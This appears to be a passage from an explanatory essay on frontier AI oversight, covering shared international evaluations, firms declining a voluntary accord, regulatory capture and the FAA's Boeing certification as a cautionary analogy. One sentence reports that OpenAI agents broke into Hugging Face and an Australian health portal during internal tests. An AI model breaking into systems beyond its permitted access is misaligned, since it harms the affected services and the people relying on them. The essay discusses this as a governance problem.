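Other countries can make the same demand. The protections Australia announced in November would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there and include independent evaluation, according to Piper Alderman. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee later suggested that developers training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. If several countries accepted the same evaluation, a developer would have more to lose by refusing it and would not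 have to repeat it for each government. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called in September for international oversight of frontier AI, but they have not created a common test.

The FMF's pilot is unlikely to include Chinese developers soon, because members also use the exchange to stop unauthorised copying of their models in China. A narrower channel for urgent warnings could still help both sides.

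### A leading firm that refuses

A voluntary body can do little about a company with its own researchers, customers and money. Amazon and Microsoft declined to sign the accord without any obvious penalty, although they may already take many of the same steps. If either refused a legally required audit, or deployed a frontier model without passing a compulsory test, it would face a court or regulator.

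Even then, a government might hesitate to block a product that millions of people and its own agencies use. The rules would be more credible if the regulator could also fine a company or restrict one dangerous feature.

A developer could also comply with a rule about releases by keeping its most dangerous model internal. Hassabis's review begins when a developer is about to release a model, so it could have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal during internal tests. The accord covers internal controls, but it is voluntary. Compulsory insurance would give a developer a reason to be careful with internal models if the policy had to cover the harm those models cause.

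### Who controls the standard

The most common objection to self-regulation is capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to police it. The companies are founding the Standards Authority themselves, so they could control it from the start. Zuckerberg's part in the accord raises the same concern. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that it was crucial to check whether the leading companies' aims match the public's interests. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the harm would require strong liability and regulation, and an end to the race between developers.

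The companies can reply that they know the most about their models and that Congress has not yet passed a law. A flawed standard now may also be better than a good one in several years, particularly if Congress can improve it later. The accord leaves room for its steps to become law. But a working voluntary scheme may also make it easier for companies to argue that no law is necessary.

An independent board would help, as long as the companies could not choose all of its members or dismiss them. Secret tests would make it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, but only if the people who write the tests do not work for the developers.

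Government agencies can also depend too heavily on the companies they regulate. The FAA, which Amodei uses as his model for an AI regulator, let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face the same temptation, because few people outside the leading laboratories have the skills or the computing power to test those laboratories' models.

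Industry funding is less of a problem when companies cannot withdraw it. Brokers have to pay FINRA's fees to stay in business, even if they dislike its decisions, whereas a developer can respond to a test result it dislikes from a voluntary body by withdrawing its money and researchers.
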